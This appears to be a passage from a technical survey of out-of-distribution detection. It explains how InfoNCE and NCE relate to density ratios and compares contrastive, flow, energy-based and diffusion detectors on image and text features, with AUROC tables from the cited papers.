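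Even an exact density may reflect distinctions that the user does not care about. Suppose the data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat, with as many dogs as cats. Each breed of dog is then a hundred times rarer than each breed of cat, so a model that captures the frequency of every breed will rate a typical dog as far more anomalous than a typical cat. This does not help a user who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats. For this purpose, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* recommends modelling the density of a coarser description of the input, such as its species, that keeps only the differences relevant to the user.

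## Contrastive representations and density in feature space

A detector can estimate the density of an image's features instead of its raw pixels. The features are the list of numbers that a trained network computes from the image shortly before its output. Contrastive learning is a common way to train such networks. Its best-known loss, InfoNCE, is named after noise-contrastive estimation and uses much of the same logic, but it does not estimate the density of the input.

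### What InfoNCE estimates

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced InfoNCE to learn features from unlabelled data. Each training example pairs an input x with a context c, such as a moment of speech and the speech just before it. The network receives the context and N candidates. One candidate, the positive, belongs to the context and so comes from p(x|c). The others, the negatives, are random inputs from p(x). A positive function f(x, c) scores how well a candidate fits the context, and the loss is

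L = −average of ln[ f(x₊, c) / Σ_j f(x_j, c) ],

where x₊ is the positive and the sum runs over all N candidates. This is the cross-entropy loss for picking out the positive.

Bayes' rule gives the ideal score. Before looking at the candidates, each is equally likely to be the positive. If candidate i is the positive, the density of the whole set is p(x_i|c) multiplied by p(x_l) for every other candidate l. Dividing by the product of all the p(x_l) gives

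P(i is the positive) = r(x_i, c) / Σ_j r(x_j, c), with r(x, c) = p(x|c)/p(x).

The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these, so f must be proportional to r for any number of negatives. The factor of proportionality can differ between contexts because it cancels in the fraction. For example, scores of 8, 1 and 1 give the first candidate a probability of 0.8, and so do scores of 80, 10 and 10.

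NCE does fix the scale. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, trace the difference to one extra class, the anchor, in which every candidate is noise. If the anchor has weight ν, the probability that candidate i is the positive becomes

r(x_i) / [ν + Σ_j r(x_j)].

Setting ν to zero gives InfoNCE. A single candidate with ν above zero gives r/(ν + r), the NCE classifier. Because ν stays fixed when all the scores are multiplied by the same factor, that factor no longer cancels, and only scores of the right size minimise the loss. Adding the anchor to InfoNCE gave much better estimates of mutual information (the average of log r over matching pairs) but did not make the learned features more useful for later tasks.

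Even with the right scale, r is not a density. In NCE, multiplying the ratio by the known noise density gives the data density, but InfoNCE draws its negatives from the data distribution itself, whose density is unknown. The ratio can even be higher for rare inputs. Suppose 90% of the images show dogs and 10% show cats, and the context reveals only which animal to expect. Knowing the context then makes a dog image 1.11 times as likely and a cat image ten times as likely. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) interprets CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, as an estimator of the same kind of ratio. CLIP's scores measure how well an image fits a caption, not how common the image is.

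### Contrastive training beside a classifier

Contrastive training can still help a detector by improving the features. Training a classifier only requires features that separate its classes. Winkens and colleagues illustrate this with two classes that differ in one coordinate and OOD points that differ from both classes in a second coordinate. An ordinary classifier's features omitted the second coordinate, and a detector built on them had an AUROC of 0.67. Contrastive training, which requires features that distinguish each training example from all the others, preserved both coordinates and raised the AUROC to 1.00.

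Their image detector works as follows:

1. Make two altered versions of each training image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. Train a network to give the two versions similar features and different images dissimilar ones. The loss has the form of InfoNCE, with f equal to the exponential of the cosine similarity divided by a constant.
2. Continue training with a classification loss added. Label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1, keeps the features of each class in a tight cluster.
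3. Fit a Gaussian to the features of each class c, with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c.
4. Compute the features z of a new image, a list of n = 6,144 numbers, and score the image by

s(x) = max_c [ −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − ln((2π)ⁿ det Σ_c) ].

The expression in brackets is twice the log-density of z under the Gaussian for class c. Its first term is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations. If a class has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a step of 0.5 is a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second.

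The table gives AUROCs with and without the two additions to ordinary classifier training. In each heading, the in-distribution dataset comes first.

| Training | CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 (near) | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (near and far) | CIFAR-10 and SVHN (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.639 | 0.811 | 0.967 |
| With label smoothing | 0.741 | 0.908 | 0.992 |
| With contrastive training | 0.721 | 0.909 | 0.988 |
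| With both | 0.783 | 0.929 | 0.995 |

Label smoothing alone helps about as much as contrastive training alone. When added to label smoothing, contrastive training contributes 0.042 on the near pair, 0.021 on the mixed pair and almost nothing on the far pair. The lead over earlier detectors is also small on the near pair, where the best of them reached an AUROC of 0.775 but, unlike this one, used labelled OOD data for tuning. On the mixed pair, outlier exposure did slightly better, at 0.933, using auxiliary images.

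The detector's worst remaining errors were on pickup trucks and buses, which it accepted as normal after training on automobiles and trucks. Contrastive training tends to make the network learn more about each image, but it does not guarantee that the network learns the details that distinguish a new class.

### Strongly altered copies as negatives

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) also gives the network artificial OOD examples. Mildly altered copies of an image, such as crops, remain positives, but copies rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees become negatives, so the network has to separate an upright horse from the same horse on its side. A second output learns to predict the rotation angle.

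The basic detection score is the cosine similarity between an input's features and those of the most similar training image, multiplied by the length of the input's feature vector. The full score combines this quantity over all four rotations and adds a term from the angle classifier. It measures closeness to the training data without estimating a density.

In one test, a single CIFAR-10 class was normal and the other nine were OOD. CSI reached a mean AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier method and 0.879 for plain contrastive training. Treating rotated copies as positives rather than negatives lowered the mean AUROC to 0.765, presumably because the network then learns to ignore orientation. With all of CIFAR-10 as unlabelled in-distribution data, CSI reached an AUROC of 0.998 on SVHN and 0.892 on CIFAR-100.

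CSI's results also show that a benchmark can mislead. The method's AUROC was 0.975 on a widely used version of LSUN, whose images contained artefacts from faulty resizing, but 0.903 on a corrected version.

The best alteration depends on the data. A rotated photograph of a texture still looks like an ordinary one, and on a texture dataset, rotated negatives made detection worse than plain contrastive training. Negatives made by adding Gaussian noise instead worked better. Tack and colleagues choose the alteration by checking how easily a plain contrastive model recognises the altered copies as OOD. As with a ratio detector trained by NCE, the user's choice of negatives affects which inputs look abnormal.

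### Why features may suit a density better than pixels

Features usually have fewer dimensions than images. A ResNet-18, a common small image network, represents a CIFAR-10 image with 512 features instead of 3,072 pixel values. This matters for NCE because the gap between data and noise tends to grow with dimension. In the example from Lee and colleagues, reducing the dimensions from 3,072 to 512 cuts the distance between the data and the matched Gaussian noise from 97 nats to about 16, just below the rough limit of 20 for classifiers. The example shows only the effect of dimension, because real features are not independent and may be much further from a Gaussian.

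Features also respond less to the fine-grained randomness that dominates pixel densities. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, trained a Glow model on the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its density estimates separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.961, whereas a Glow model trained on pixels had assigned higher density to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

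In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show that the density is the best possible score if OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the feature space, because it then ranks inputs exactly as the density ratio does. They suspect that a suitable change of coordinates can always make OOD inputs uniform, but those coordinates would depend on the OOD distribution, which someone building a detector does not know.

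### Density models fitted to pretrained features

Cook and colleagues' flow works with any trained classifier and needs no class labels or OOD examples. They scale each feature vector to length one, train the flow on these vectors for one pass over the data, and flag images to which the flow assigns low density. The table gives AUROCs with ImageNet as the in-distribution data and two classifiers, ResNet-50 and Swin-T. ReAct, the strongest competitor, caps unusually large feature values and then scores an image from the classifier's outputs.

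| OOD images | Flow, ResNet-50 | ReAct, ResNet-50 | Flow, Swin-T | ReAct, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.982 | 0.904 | 0.929 | 0.855 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.818 | 0.964 | 0.922 | 0.900 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.786 | 0.944 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.725 | 0.919 | 0.770 | 0.793 |

With ResNet-50, the flow is much better on textures and much worse on everything else. With Swin-T, it does better on three of the four datasets, so the features matter as much as the density model.

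Stopping after one pass is essential. When Cook and colleagues continued training one flow for a thousand passes, its AUROC fell from 0.961 to 0.844, and the decline began long before the density it assigned to held-out images stopped improving. Scaling the vectors to length one may contribute, because it puts them all on the surface of a sphere. That surface has no volume, so a flow can keep raising the density there without limit.

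HEAT, a detector by Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, comes closer to NCE. It starts from a simple model q(z) of the features, such as a mixture of Gaussians, and multiplies it by a learned correction:

p(z) ∝ q(z) · exp(−E(z)),

where E is a small neural network. NCE can learn exactly this kind of correction, with q as the noise, and Lafon and colleagues cite it as a precedent. They nevertheless train E by maximum likelihood, with samples from Langevin dynamics. On CIFAR-10, the correction lowered the FPR95 of the Gaussian mixture by 4.7 percentage points for near-OOD images and left it stable for far-OOD ones. *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that a correction of this kind equals or improves on strong Gaussian and nearest-neighbour baselines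 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

NCE could replace the Langevin sampling when q is a Gaussian mixture, which is easy to sample and has a density formula. It would not work directly with HEAT's other starting point, a score computed from the classifier's outputs, because that score has neither property.

Järve and colleagues tested a stronger density estimator, a diffusion model, on ResNet-18 features from the OpenOOD benchmark. The table compares the diffusion model's log-density with a Gaussian that ignores correlations between features, KNN (which measures distance to nearby training examples), and the best result from six leading methods, including KNN.

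| In-distribution data and test | Diffusion density | Gaussian density | KNN | Best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.873 | 0.692 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.917 | 0.754 | 0.930 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.824 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.816 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.638 | 0.772 | 0.932 | 0.939 |

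On the CIFAR datasets, the diffusion density is far better than the Gaussian and within 0.05 of the best method. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, it is close to chance on near-OOD images and worse than the Gaussian on both tests. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes. KNN, which needs no density model, scores higher than the diffusion density in every row.

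Cook, Lafon, Järve and their colleagues all fitted their densities by methods other than NCE, so their results indicate how well a density over features can perform, but not whether NCE would estimate it well.

### What features can hide

No density estimate can recover information that the network has discarded. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* demonstrates this with a ResNet-18 trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs overlap with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detects dogs with an AUROC of just 0.537.

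Features can also contain information that makes detection worse. The same paper kept only the directions in feature space that best separated ImageNet from a particular OOD dataset, which improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than ten percentage points on average. But keeping the best directions for one OOD dataset worsened detection on others, and finding these directions required OOD examples.

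A third experiment in the paper started with a Gaussian model of ImageNet features, with one cluster per class. Gradually replacing its fitted covariance with the identity matrix made the density less accurate but steadily improved detection. Together with the overtrained flow result, this suggests that the link between better density and better detection is as unreliable for features as for pixels.

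Le Lan and Dinh's objection that a density depends on the choice of coordinates also applies to features. Cook and colleagues discard the length of the feature vector because it mostly reflects the classifier's confidence, and they report that this improves detection of far-OOD images. Tack and colleagues multiply their score by the length because contrastive training tends to increase it for in-distribution images. Each choice worked with the network it was used on, but neither follows from the theory of density estimation.

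### Features of large pretrained models

Better features have since improved detection more than better density models have. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compared two detectors on 59 pairings of a pretrained model with an image or text task. It used no class labels and left the pretrained models unchanged.

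The first detector fits a single Gaussian to all the features and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance. The second, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and computes

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z),

where s is the slope of the log-density at z and κ measures how sharply the log-density curves downwards there. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, s is −z and κ is d, so T is ‖z‖²/d. This is close to 1 for typical samples and 0 at the origin. ReSCOPED flags inputs whose T is unusual for the training data, which makes it a test of typicality. It adds about 5.4 milliseconds per input to Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters.

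ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 0.943 with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD images, using features from the large version of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. Winkens and colleagues had reached 0.783 on this pair in 2020. The comparison is not quite fair, because DINOv3 learned from a very large collection of web images that probably includes the kinds of object in both datasets, even though the OOD images are new to the detector.

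On the weaker features from BERT, an older language model, ReSCOPED was better at detecting unfamiliar user requests, and the Gaussian was better at detecting text from a different source. With the larger DINOv3 and Qwen3 models, the two performed almost equally well. If a single Gaussian does nearly as well as a diffusion model on such features, a more accurate density from NCE could do little to improve these results.

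Density estimation is still difficult with large models. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats direct density estimates as unreliable on the high-dimensional features of DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, and measures angles between feature vectors instead. It also reports that a standard classifier stays overconfident on features very different from its training data.

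Detectors also make more errors on harder tests. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* trained a linear classifier on features from both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD set, to tell the two apart. Its AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with the largest DINOv2 model, and the best detectors that used no OOD examples did clearly worse. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.
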